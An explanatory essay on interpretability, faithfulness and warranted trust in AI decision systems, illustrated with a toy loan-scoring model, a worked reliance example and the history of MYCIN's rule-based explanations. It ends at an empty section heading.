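# Interpretability and Trust in AI Decision Systems

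## What does it mean to understand an AI decision?

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand the factors behind a system's output. The term is used mostly for programs that help decide whether a bank lends to someone, whether an employer interviews them, or how a hospital treats them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an introductory brief that many laws and institutions assume someone can ask how a decision was made. A job candidate who sues for discrimination and a bank customer who asks why their credit limit is low both rely on this, but if a program made the decision, there may be nobody who can explain it.

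Researchers do not agree on what "interpretable" means. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. Those ideas are easier to distinguish when applied to a specific system.

### A decision system and a loan

Most decision systems have the same few parts. The inputs are features, which are pieces of data about a case, such as income or age. A program turns the features into a score, and a decision rule, often a threshold, turns the score into a recommendation. A decision-maker, the person who receives the recommendation, then follows or rejects it. Sometimes another program acts on the recommendation without human review. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of spam filters, which discard any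 message that the model rates as spam with more than a set level of confidence.

In a rule-based system, people write the if-then rules that turn features into a score. In a learned model, a training procedure fits that calculation to a large number of past cases and their outcomes.

Take a person who applies for a loan. She earns 32,000 a year, she owes 40% of her income, and she has one missed payment on her record. Suppose the lender has fitted a very simple model to its past loans:

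score = 50 + income in thousands − debt as a percentage of income − 10 for each missed payment

The system recommends approval at 40 points or more. The applicant gets 50 + 32 − 40 − 10 = 32, so the system recommends refusal. A real credit model would have more features and less tidy numbers, but even with this simple one we can ask what she or the loan officer would need in order to understand the result.

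### Understanding the cause and predicting the output

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what AI researchers can learn from philosophy and psychology, defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Miller credits the definition to Biran and Cotton, but their own wording, quoted in the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), was about whether people can understand a system's operations. Miller's version narrows the question from how the whole system operates to what caused one decision.

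Miller points AI researchers to Halpern and Pearl's formal definition of an actual cause. Informally, a set of facts is an actual cause of an event if the facts and the event are both real, the event would not have happened had those facts been different in some way, and the set contains nothing irrelevant. The missed payment meets this definition, because without it the applicant would have scored 42. Her debt does too, since at 32% of income she would have reached 40, and so does her income, since 40,000 a year would have been enough for approval. Each of the three is a driver, a factor that changes the system's output when it changes, and each could have turned the refusal into an approval on its own.

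So the refusal has no single cause, even in a model with three features. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a basic difficulty, because people can nearly always explain the same output in many ways, and it is not obvious what makes one explanation better than another. In ordinary conversation, the wording of the question narrows the choice. Miller's survey found that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, and that they expect to hear one or two causes. The same refusal can therefore have different true explanations, depending on the comparison. If the applicant's brother has the same income and debt but a clean record, and he got a loan, then the answer to "why me and not him?" is the missed payment. If her colleague earns the same and also missed a payment, but got the loan while owing only 25%,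 the answer is her debt.

A rival definition leaves out causes and defines interpretability as the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. The textbook chapter *Interpretability* presents it alongside Miller's and credits it to Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*. This definition is attractive because researchers can measure it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes two tests. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and must say what the model will output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the output and an explanation, and must say what the model will output for an altered version of the input. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe a version of the counterfactual test that is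 closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, in which people must say which change to the input would produce the desired output. They also stress that in forward simulation people must predict the model's output even when it is wrong, so knowing the correct answers is not enough to pass.

The two definitions are different, though they may look interchangeable because anyone who has the loan formula satisfies both. The magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes an image classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. The classifier may learn to label anything orange a basketball, and it will still score well on new pictures of the same kind. A person watching it could predict its answers perfectly by looking for basketballs, but would be wrong about the cause of every answer. The person would discover the mistake only when the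 classifier was shown a different orange object, such as a traffic cone.

Someone can also know a real cause of one decision and still mispredict another. If the loan applicant is told that her missed payment tipped the decision, she might well guess that the system would approve someone with a clean record who earns 60,000 and owes 75% of that. But that person's score is 35, and the system recommends refusal.

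The definition about causes seems closer to what people want to know when they ask about a decision that went against them. The definition about prediction is a useful check on it, because someone who claims to understand a system but cannot predict what it will do next has probably misunderstood something.

### Transparency and after-the-fact explanation

Lipton sorted the ways to understand a model into two groups. The first is transparency, which means some grasp of how the model works. The second is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains an output of a model that has already been trained.

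Lipton looked for transparency at three levels. A whole model is transparent, or "simulatable", if a person can work through every calculation from the input and the model's numbers in a reasonable time. The loan formula passes this test. A formula of the same shape with four thousand features would not, so he denied that linear formulas, rule lists or decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions) are interpretable by nature. A big enough one could be harder to follow than a small neural network.

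The parts of a model are transparent if each input, number and calculation has a plain meaning, such as "ten points off for each missed payment". Lipton called this decomposability, and warned against taking these meanings at face value. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the data also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency, so the weight does not describe vaccination alone.

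Finally, the training method can be transparent. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even on new data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks, whose training works well in practice for reasons researchers could not fully explain.

Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, still sort their models by this division, and cap the depth of their decision trees to keep them simulatable. But the division has not settled what "interpretability" means. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) ties interpretability to the form of the model, whatever the data or the subject, but adds conditions unrelated to form, such as whether outsiders can query the model and whether its makers have released the code. Those conditions matter for loans because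 a lender could use the three-feature formula above but keep it secret, in which case its simplicity would not help the applicant.

After-the-fact explanation doesn't require the model to take any particular form. The explanation may be a sentence, a picture that highlights part of an image, or a list of similar past cases. Lipton observed that this is also the only kind of interpretability humans have. Nobody can step through the calculations in a loan officer's brain. The officer gives reasons afterwards, and the process that produces those reasons may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

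### One decision or the whole model

Doshi-Velez and Kim also distinguish between local understanding of one decision, such as the rejection of a loan application, and global understanding of the general patterns in a model. They suggest that people need local understanding when they want a justification for a specific decision, and that global understanding matters for science and for detecting bias.

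In the toy formula, understanding one decision nearly gives an understanding of the whole model, because a missed payment lowers every applicant's score by ten points. This isn't true of more complicated models. A model might ignore missed payments unless the applicant owes more than a third of her income, and then lower her score severely for them. An explanation of one refusal would be correct for that applicant but would mislead the next applicant who read it. Lipton gives an extreme case from image recognition, where a common form of explanation is a map of the regions that most affect the output. He warns that changing a single pixel may make the map look very different.

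Mattioli and colleagues argue that a complete explanation, with the full model and its training data, would be incomprehensible to a person. In their view, an explanation a person can follow has to leave things out, so it can only be approximately correct. They think this holds even for accurate models with a simple form.

### Knowing the drivers and making sense of the decision

So far understanding has meant knowing what produced the output, but people often want to see why a recommendation is reasonable given everything they already know. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, draws on experimental psychology to separate these two kinds of understanding. It uses "explainability" for a description of the mechanism and "interpretability" for a simple sense of what the output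 means for the person's goals and values. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) makes the same distinction. This use of "interpretability" is narrower than Miller's, and many writers treat the two words as synonyms, so it is safer to go by what an author means than by which word the author uses.

A person can know what drove a decision without being able to make sense of it, or the reverse. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that said a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. This made no sense to anyone with medical knowledge. But hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment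 worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A doctor who knows this can see that the rule makes sense as a description of the records, and that nobody should use it to send asthmatics home.

The asthma rule also shows that what drives a model's output need not cause anything in the world. Asthma lowered the predicted risk even though it made the illness more dangerous. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) makes the general point that such models learn whatever reduces prediction error, so even a fully transparent one does not show users what causes what.

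In Broniatowski's examples, by contrast, people can understand an output without knowing the mechanism that produced it. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the motorist knows to visit a mechanic and doesn't need to know about the irregular fuel flow that triggered it. Similarly, a system might advise a doctor not to prescribe antibiotics for a sore throat, using a formula that combines about ten symptoms and puts the chance of a bacterial infection at 5 to 10%. The doctor can understand the advice without the formula: antibiotics would almost certainly not help, they could have unpleasant side effects, and needless use breeds resistance. She can also see when to depart from the advice, such as when a patient is unusually prone to bacterial infections.

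This second kind of understanding can mislead. A loan officer who reads "refuse" and sees a missed payment in the file will probably find the recommendation sensible. He would find it just as sensible if it came from a model that ignored missed payments and marked the applicant down for her postcode, because he would have supplied the reason himself.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. The officer's explanation in the postcode case is plausible but completely unfaithful. Miller similarly distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it, which means arguing that the decision is good. A lender could justify the refusal by citing the risks of heavy debt, whether or not debt affected the score.

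Atf and Lewis point out that a second model built to explain the first may match its predictions and still not reflect its computations. For example, if the customers with heavy debts are mostly the same people who miss payments, a model that uses only debt and a model that uses only missed payments will make nearly the same recommendations, but an explanation drawn from one will misdescribe the other.

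Lipton describes two models for playing a game. One chooses the moves, and researchers trained the other to explain the strategy by imitating human players' explanations of their own play. Its explanations may sound right but have little to do with how the first model chose the moves. He adds that people also give plausible explanations that don't reflect how they decided, and mentions admissions decisions in which talk of "leadership" or "originality" concealed racial or gender discrimination.

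### Who needs to understand what

Broniatowski insists that the question is always "interpretable for whom?". *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) lists the roles around a system, including people who create it, make decisions with it, are affected by those decisions, or examine it. They have different goals and would find different kinds of understanding useful.

A loan officer must decide whether to follow a model's recommendation on a particular application, perhaps in a few minutes. He may know facts missing from the model's data, such as that the applicant was in hospital during the month of a missed payment. To use that fact, he needs to know whether the missed payment affected the recommendation, and roughly how much. Whether knowing this gives him reason to trust the system is a separate question.

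The affected person is the applicant. Lipton mentions that an applicant may want to strengthen her next application, or to overturn a decision she suspects rests on a false premise. For either, she needs to know what actually drove the score. Under a US credit regulation that Broniatowski quotes, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A reason that merely sounds sensible would not meet this requirement for faithfulness.

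Developers want to see the mechanism in detail because they are looking for faults. When Caruana and colleagues plotted how their pneumonia model used heart rate, the curve had an odd shape. They found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. Developers need to see such details, but a doctor at the bedside has no time for them. Broniatowski warns that developers who don't know the field can check that a model meets its accuracy target and still miss what its outputs mean for the people who use it.

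Auditors mostly need to understand the whole model, or at least its behaviour over many cases. Suppose the lender's formula treats every applicant alike, but the records of missed payments contain more errors for some groups than for others. The applicant's refusal letter could explain her score faithfully and completely without revealing this disparity. An auditor would have to compare thousands of applications and check where the records came from to find it.

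## Why would understanding a system give grounds for trusting it?

A loan officer who receives an AI system's recommendation has to decide how far to trust it, and many researchers expect an explanation to help him. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of studies that measured users' trust, calls this expectation the "explainability-trust hypothesis", a term it takes from Kästner and colleagues. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is only that explanations make people trust a system more, which leaves out why they would be right to trust it more.

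The fuller argument is that an explanation helps the officer understand how the system works, so he can better anticipate when it will be right. He then follows the recommendations he expects to be right and rejects the others. For example, if an explanation shows that the missed payment was decisive in the refusal, and he knows that the applicant was in hospital that month, he can see that the model has probably overestimated the risk, so he has a reason to overrule it.

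The officer here is anticipating an error, which is harder than predicting an output. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish between knowing the right answer to a case, knowing the model's answer, and knowing whether the two differ. Forward simulation tests only whether people know the model's answer. Someone who works through the loan formula by hand can predict every output and still not know which refused applicants would have repaid.

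### Performance, process and purpose

Engineers and psychologists were studying trust in machines well before this debate about explanations. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed research on systems such as autopilots, factory controllers and navigation aids. They define trust as a person's attitude that the machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose. Three kinds of information can support this attitude. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works, and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that.

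For the lender's model, performance would be its record of predicting who repays, process would be the formula, and purpose might be to predict default on personal loans but not on business loans. Knowing one of these helps a person guess the others. An explanation mostly adds to what the officer knows about process, which he can use to work out how the system will perform in conditions its record does not cover. If he knows that the formula includes current income but leaves out the employer, he can expect it to overestimate how likely workers are to repay when their factory closes next month, even if it has never made that mistake before.

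Some studies in the review fit the idea that anticipation matters. A small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and people kept relying on faulty automation when they already knew about the fault.

But Lee and See think trust is partly a substitute for understanding as well as a product of it, because it guides people when a system is too complex to understand completely. People also base trust on reputation, gossip and feelings. In Lee and See's model, feelings affect a person's analysis more than the analysis affects the feelings. One study they cite found that a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, although the photograph gave readers no evidence that the article was correct.

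### Vulnerability, anticipation and contracts

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi et al. (2020) tried to define when trust in an AI system has the right kind of cause. Their account begins with vulnerability, meaning that the person must believe an unwelcome outcome is possible. A loan officer risks approving someone who defaults, and an applicant risks an undeserved refusal or higher interest rate. They hold that trust requires such a risk, so an experiment that merely asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust.

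People accept the risk because they expect the system to behave as intended. Jacovi and Miller want the intended behaviour stated explicitly, and call it a contract. For a credit model, one contract might be that its recommendations are correct, and another that it does not discriminate by race. An officer could sensibly trust the model under one contract and distrust it under the other. Trust also depends on context, since a model that classifies medical samples well may do badly on samples with features that were rare in its training data.

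Their example of trust in correctness is probably the best case for explanations. A model that makes yes-or-no decisions and is right half the time is no better than a coin overall, but its errors may follow a pattern. If an explanation reveals the pattern, a person can tell when the model is likely to be right, and so when to trust it. They suggest a credit model that is more accurate for some groups of applicants than for others.

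Suppose the model judges 50 applicants with steady jobs and gets 40 right, then judges 50 seasonal workers and gets 10 right. An explanation shows that its output depends almost entirely on the latest payslip. The officer knows that seasonal workers' payslips often look best just before the work stops, so he follows the model on the applicants with steady jobs and decides the others himself. The model is right in only 50 of the 100 cases, but it is right in 80% of the cases where he uses it. Jacovi and Miller conclude that trust in a model's correctness is really about whether the user has access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than about its general accuracy.

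Jacovi and Miller note that calibrated probabilities can have the same effect as explanations. If a model is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and about half the time when it reports 50%, the officer knows which recommendations to doubt without an explanation about payslips.

### Warranted trust

A system is trustworthy under a contract if it can keep that contract. Trustworthiness is therefore a property of the system, while trust is an attitude of the person, and either can exist without the other. Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. We can test this by asking whether the person's trust would change if someone made the system better or worse at keeping the contract.

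Their example is a model with a polished interface. A large budget can pay for both a good model and good design, so the two often go together. An officer who trusts the model because its recommendations have been good would trust it less if they got worse. If he trusts it because the screens look professional, worse recommendations would not change his trust, so it is unwarranted, even if the model happens to be excellent and never fails him. This standard is stricter than the one they find in sociology, where trust is justified if the other party does not betray it. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) raises a similar worry about research that aims to get users to trust systems, because marketing can win users' trust without making the systems any better.

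Distrust can also be warranted, and it is useful because the officer who distrusts the payslip model for seasonal workers can still use it for everyone else.

Warranted trust can come from observed reasoning, which Jacovi and Miller call intrinsic, or from observed behaviour, which they call extrinsic. A patient might trust one doctor for citing respectable studies and another for a long history of correct diagnoses. For observed reasoning to produce trust, the person must understand how the system really reached its output, and the reasoning must match their existing idea of good reasoning. A layperson cannot gain this kind of trust in a small decision tree for a specialised medical problem, however easy it is to read, because they don't know what the tree should contain. The understanding doesn't have to be detailed, though. Someone might only want to know that a text classifier ignores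 the number of commas.

Trust based on observed behaviour doesn't require understanding a system's reasoning, and some people hold that a good enough record makes such understanding unnecessary. But this trust is only as good as the evaluation behind it, which has to use test cases that resemble the ones the system will meet and a measure of success that matches the contract.

Observed reasoning corresponds roughly to what Lee and See call process, and observed behaviour to what they call performance. Their third category, purpose, has no real counterpart, because Jacovi and Miller count trust based on the developers as trust in people. This may matter a good deal in practice. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, interviewed seven people who work on AI systems and seven people affected by decisions made with them, and found that other people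 influenced trust in the systems more than the systems' features did. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but an applicant who trusts a credit model because she trusts her bank manager is not basing her trust on an understanding of the model.

### Trust and reliance

Reliance is behaviour, so the officer relies on the system when he follows its recommendation, even if he doesn't trust it and is only doing what his manager expects. People can also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust their automation but have no time to switch it on.

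People's trust in a system and their reliance on it are related, but not closely enough for one to measure the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores on a trust questionnaire and their tendency to follow an AI system's advice, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, concludes that trust ratings do not reveal whether people rely on a system appropriately. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) suggests that researchers have disagreed about whether transparency increases trust partly because some measured people's attitudes and others measured their behaviour.

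Appropriate reliance means following recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Overreliance is following wrong recommendations, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. Lee and See, who advise engineers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust", give examples of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

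### A hundred cases

Greater trust is the wrong goal because it can lead an officer to accept an AI system's mistakes. Suppose the system recommends yes or no in 100 cases and is right in 80. The officer alone would be right in 70, including 14 of the 20 cases where the system is wrong.

| | Officer alone is right | Officer alone is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 56 | 24 |
| AI is wrong | 14 | 6 |

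If he always follows the AI, he gets 80 right. If he follows it only when it is right and otherwise keeps his own answer, he gets 94. In the remaining six cases both are wrong, so choosing between them cannot help. An explanation can therefore add at most 14 correct answers by helping him choose between the two answers, compared with always following the AI.

Those 14 cases are hard to pick out. The officer and the AI disagree in 38 cases, and the AI is right in 24 of them. If he can't tell one disagreement from another, his best policy is to follow the AI every time, which again gives him 80 correct decisions. To do better, he needs more information, from an explanation or another source. The most he could get right also depends on how much his errors overlap with the AI's. If he were right in only five of the AI's 20 errors, perhaps because both relied on the same misleading credit file,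 always choosing correctly between his answer and the AI's would give him 85. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly compares people with a benchmark that makes the best use of the information in both their own predictions and the AI's.

Suppose the officer begins by following the AI in a random half of the disagreements, and gets 56 + 12 + 7 = 75 right. He then sees explanations that impress him so much that he follows the AI every time, and his score rises to 80. A colleague also starts at 75, but she uses the explanations to decide when to follow the AI. She follows it in 14 of the 24 disagreements where it is right and in only four of the 14 where it is wrong, so she gets 56 + 14 + 10 = 80. They have the same score, but she catches ten of the AI's errors and he no longer catches any.

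*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) warns that accuracy alone cannot distinguish these two kinds of improvement. It reports that in earlier experiments, explanations made people follow advice more without helping them tell right advice from wrong. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that distinguish the two kinds of improvement. The first is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right. He switches in all 24 of these cases, and she switches in 14. The second is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. He never does, and she does in 10 of 14 cases.

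Extra trust helps even less when the AI is less accurate than the officer. If he were right in 80 cases and the AI in 70, an explanation that persuaded him to follow the AI every time would lead him to make ten fewer correct decisions.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues against judging reliance by results. Two loan applications might have identical details and receive identical recommendations, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, following the recommendation was appropriate in the first case and overreliance in the second, though nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate when the person has reason to expect the AI to do better than they would. This seems fairer to the officer. It also means that he could reach 94 in the example only if someone could have spotted the AI's errors at the time,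 and with loans some errors will be bad luck.

### What each link needs

An explanation improves the officer's picture of the system only if it is faithful. If it cites the missed payment when the model used the postcode, he will use what he knows about the hospital stay to correct a mistake the model never made. Fok and Weld think that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation lets a person check the answer. If a system highlights a path through a maze, anyone can trace it and see that it leads out, however the system found it. This argument is convincing for mazes, but the officer cannot check today whether an applicant will repay in three years, so he has to judge the recommendation partly by how the model produced it.

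The officer also has to pay attention. Lee and See describe experiments in which people whose only task was to monitor automation noticed almost all of its failures, while those who also had other tasks missed many more. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. So in the hundred cases, the officer would look least closely at the six where he and the AI make the same mistake.

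A person who understands how a system works still needs relevant knowledge to judge when it will be wrong. Chen and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that once people have seen a model's answer, an explanation derived only from the model cannot help them judge whether the answer is right unless they know something about the task. The explanation carries information about the model, and the model's answer is already its best guess. They imagine an alien who reads no human language and must sort articles by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model connects this string of symbols with sport, but not whether that connection is correct.

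People who know the task can ask whether the model used relevant information and used it sensibly. They might object to a prediction of reoffending that depends on race, or to one that treats more education as a sign of higher risk. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier work in which people who developed an accurate picture of an AI's strengths and weaknesses got better results with it, even though the AI itself was no more accurate. But Fok and Weld point out that a model can be wrong for reasons that look plausible, or right for reasons that look bad, and either may mislead a knowledgeable person.

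Finally, the officer has to act on what he expects. Lee and See report that people with little confidence in their own abilities are more inclined to rely on automation. An officer who has noticed the month in hospital and understands how it affected the score may still let the refusal stand because he doubts his own judgment.

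## How did rule-based systems explain their decisions?

A rule-based system can explain a decision by showing a trace, which lists the rules it applied, the facts it compared with each rule's conditions, and the conclusions it drew.

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring formula, which resembles the points-based scorecards some lenders use, with one written rule: refuse the loan if debt exceeds 35% of income, unless income is at least 50,000. The program approves everyone else. The applicant earns 32,000 and owes 40% of it, so the program recommends refusal. If she asks "why was I refused?", it can print this trace:

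1. Your application gives your debt as 40% of your income. This is more than 35%, so Rule 1 recommends refusal unless its exception applies.
2. Your application gives your income as 32,000. This is less than 50,000, so the exception does not apply.
3. Rule 1 recommends refusal.

The trace is faithful because the program records each step as it runs. The applicant can also see that her missed payment made no difference, since the only rule doesn't include it.

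She can work out what would have changed the result, though this takes some care. She owes 12,800, so paying off 1,600 would bring her debt down to 35% of her income. Without paying off any debt, she could qualify by earning about 36,600, because her debt would then be just under 35% of her income, though the trace might wrongly lead her to think she needed to earn 50,000.

### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

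Most real systems have many rules, and the conclusion of one is often a condition of another. The best-known example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. It started with 200 rules and had almost 500 by 1978, according to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*. Under one rule, if an unidentified organism is rod-shaped, aerobic and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is strong evidence that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes E. coli.

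MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules with conclusions about identity and checked their conditions. If a condition hadn't yet been evaluated, evaluating it became a new goal, with its own rules to check. When no rule could supply a fact it needed, MYCIN prompted the doctor for it. It stored all these goals and rules in a "history tree".

A doctor could explore MYCIN's reasoning tree with two commands. WHY moved up towards the goal, and HOW moved down towards the evidence. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It lists three facts already established and shows the rule that needs the answer as a fourth. When the doctor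 types WHY again, it replies that it needs the category to identify the organism. The doctor then uses HOW to ask where two of the established facts came from. One came from another rule, and the doctor had typed in the other earlier.

After a session, doctors could also ask why MYCIN had ruled out a particular conclusion. The program looked up the rules that would have led to that conclusion and reported what had prevented it from using them. Miller found that people typically ask this kind of "why this and not that?" question.

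The developers built every rule from a library of 60 basic components and gave each component an English template. The program used these templates to translate any rule into English, so nobody had to write the explanations one by one. If someone changed a rule, its explanation changed too.

### Certainty factors

Few medical rules hold without exception, so most of MYCIN's rules had a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that measured how strongly the rule's conditions supported or opposed its conclusion. If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors X and Y, the program combined them as X + Y(1 − X). For example, factors of 0.4 and 0.5 gave 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

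MYCIN's certainty factors made its traces harder to interpret. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, explains that most of the factors combined the probability of a conclusion with the costs and benefits of acting on it. For patients with burns, the rules gave extra weight to the bacterium Pseudomonas because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. A doctor who saw a factor of 0.8 in a trace could not tell how much of it reflected probability rather than the danger of missing the diagnosis.

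The arithmetic could also go wrong when every rule looked sensible. MYCIN originally totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the evidence for an organism to 0.999. A single contrary rule with a factor of 0.8 would then reduce the result to 0.199, just below the 0.2 that MYCIN required before it would use a conclusion in further rules. A doctor who checked the trace rule by rule would have found nothing to object to, because the fault was in how MYCIN combined the rules. The developers noticed that this occasionally produced wrong inferences, and in about 1977 they adopted a new formula that gives 0.99 in the same case.

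*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them.

### Good advice that nobody used

MYCIN's advice was good. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues collected treatment recommendations for ten difficult cases of meningitis from MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, three less senior people and the doctors who had treated the patients. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the recommendations without knowing who had made them, or that one source was a computer. They judged 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the Stanford specialists and 30% for a medical student.

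The study covered only ten cases, so MYCIN's lead over the best Stanford specialist, who scored 62.5%, means little. But the study is good evidence that MYCIN performed at about the specialists' level on this task. It isn't evidence about MYCIN's explanations, because the raters saw only the recommended treatments.

No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives mostly mundane reasons. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and retype laboratory results that were already on other Stanford computers, and a session could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most doctors were also satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. The team had trouble getting funding for more rules and wanted to move on to a new system. Active work stopped in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made the rules badly outdated. So MYCIN's failure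 to enter practice doesn't show that doctors had no use for explanations, and nobody tested whether the explanations would have helped on a ward.

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians, who rated 15 possible requirements for a computer adviser from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The physicians rated the ability to explain its decisions highest, with an average of 1.42. "Never make an incorrect diagnosis" averaged −0.45, lower than almost every other requirement. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a system that gave advice dogmatically, even if it was accurate.

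Teach and Shortliffe's survey is weaker evidence than it looks. It measured what doctors said they wanted, and 46% of them had no experience with computers. More than half had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the rest came from Stanford or affiliated practices. Doctors might have given perfect accuracy a low score only because they thought it was unrealistic to demand. Teach and Shortliffe also recommended that explanations be "understandable and persuasive", although persuasion alone would not justify doctors' trust.

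### Why the rule is there

The most influential criticism of MYCIN's explanations came from Clancey, who had helped develop them. He built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and found that the rules left out much of what a student needed to know.

The main example in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. A trace of the system's reasoning can show that the patient is six and that the rule applies, but not the reason for the rule, which is that the drug collects in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can judge when to break the rule. If a child has a deadly infection and no other drug will work, discoloured teeth are the lesser harm, but a doctor with only the trace would not know how serious the drug's harm was.

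Likewise, the loan trace shows that 40% is more than 35%, but not why the limit is 35%. The applicant would get the same trace whether the lender had found that defaults rise sharply above that level or a manager had picked a number that sounded prudent.

Clancey also found that the conditions in a rule could serve different purposes. One rule applies to patients who are over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition is there to screen out children, who are assumed not to be alcoholics, but the rule lists it next to alcoholism as if both were medical evidence. The order of MYCIN's questions could also be misleading. MYCIN might ask about alcohol before steroids only because someone had entered the alcohol rule first.

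MYCIN's developers admit in *Major Lessons from This Work* that the system used one format for causes, definitions, statistical correlations and rules of thumb. It could therefore treat "streptomycin can cause deafness" and "all E. coli are gram-negative rods" as the same kind of statement.

### XPLAIN and the missing justifications

Swartout argued in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that programmers need to know why a step is reasonable when they write it, but leave that reason out of the code because the computer can carry out the step without it. A program that explains itself by translating its code into English therefore can't explain why its steps are reasonable.

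Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, used a separate program to write the advisory system. He gave this program facts about the subject and general principles for using them. It broke broad goals down into detailed steps and recorded which facts and principles led to each step. XPLAIN could consult this record when someone asked for a justification. Swartout developed XPLAIN for the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an existing program that adjusted doses of a heart drug.

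For the lender, the facts might include "people who owe more relative to their income have less left for repayments", and one principle might be "check for anything that makes repayment less likely". The program would derive a debt check from these two statements, and could show them to an applicant who asked why her debt mattered. But it could justify the 35% figure only if someone had also supplied evidence for it.

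It is also unclear how far a justification should go. Clancey points out that an explanation of the tetracycline rule could continue down to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. People usually stop asking when they reach an idea that already makes sense to them, for example that black teeth are undesirable. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype that tried to choose suitable explanations for each user, partly by tracking which ideas were complex and which were important.

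However, an explanation can satisfy people and still be false. Medical students used to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited that account, though Clancey notes that it is still a useful way to remember the rule. He had once thought of justifications in general as objective accounts of why a rule is correct, but in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) he regarded them as rationales that help later readers understand why someone wrote the rule, and improve it.

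### Thousands of rules

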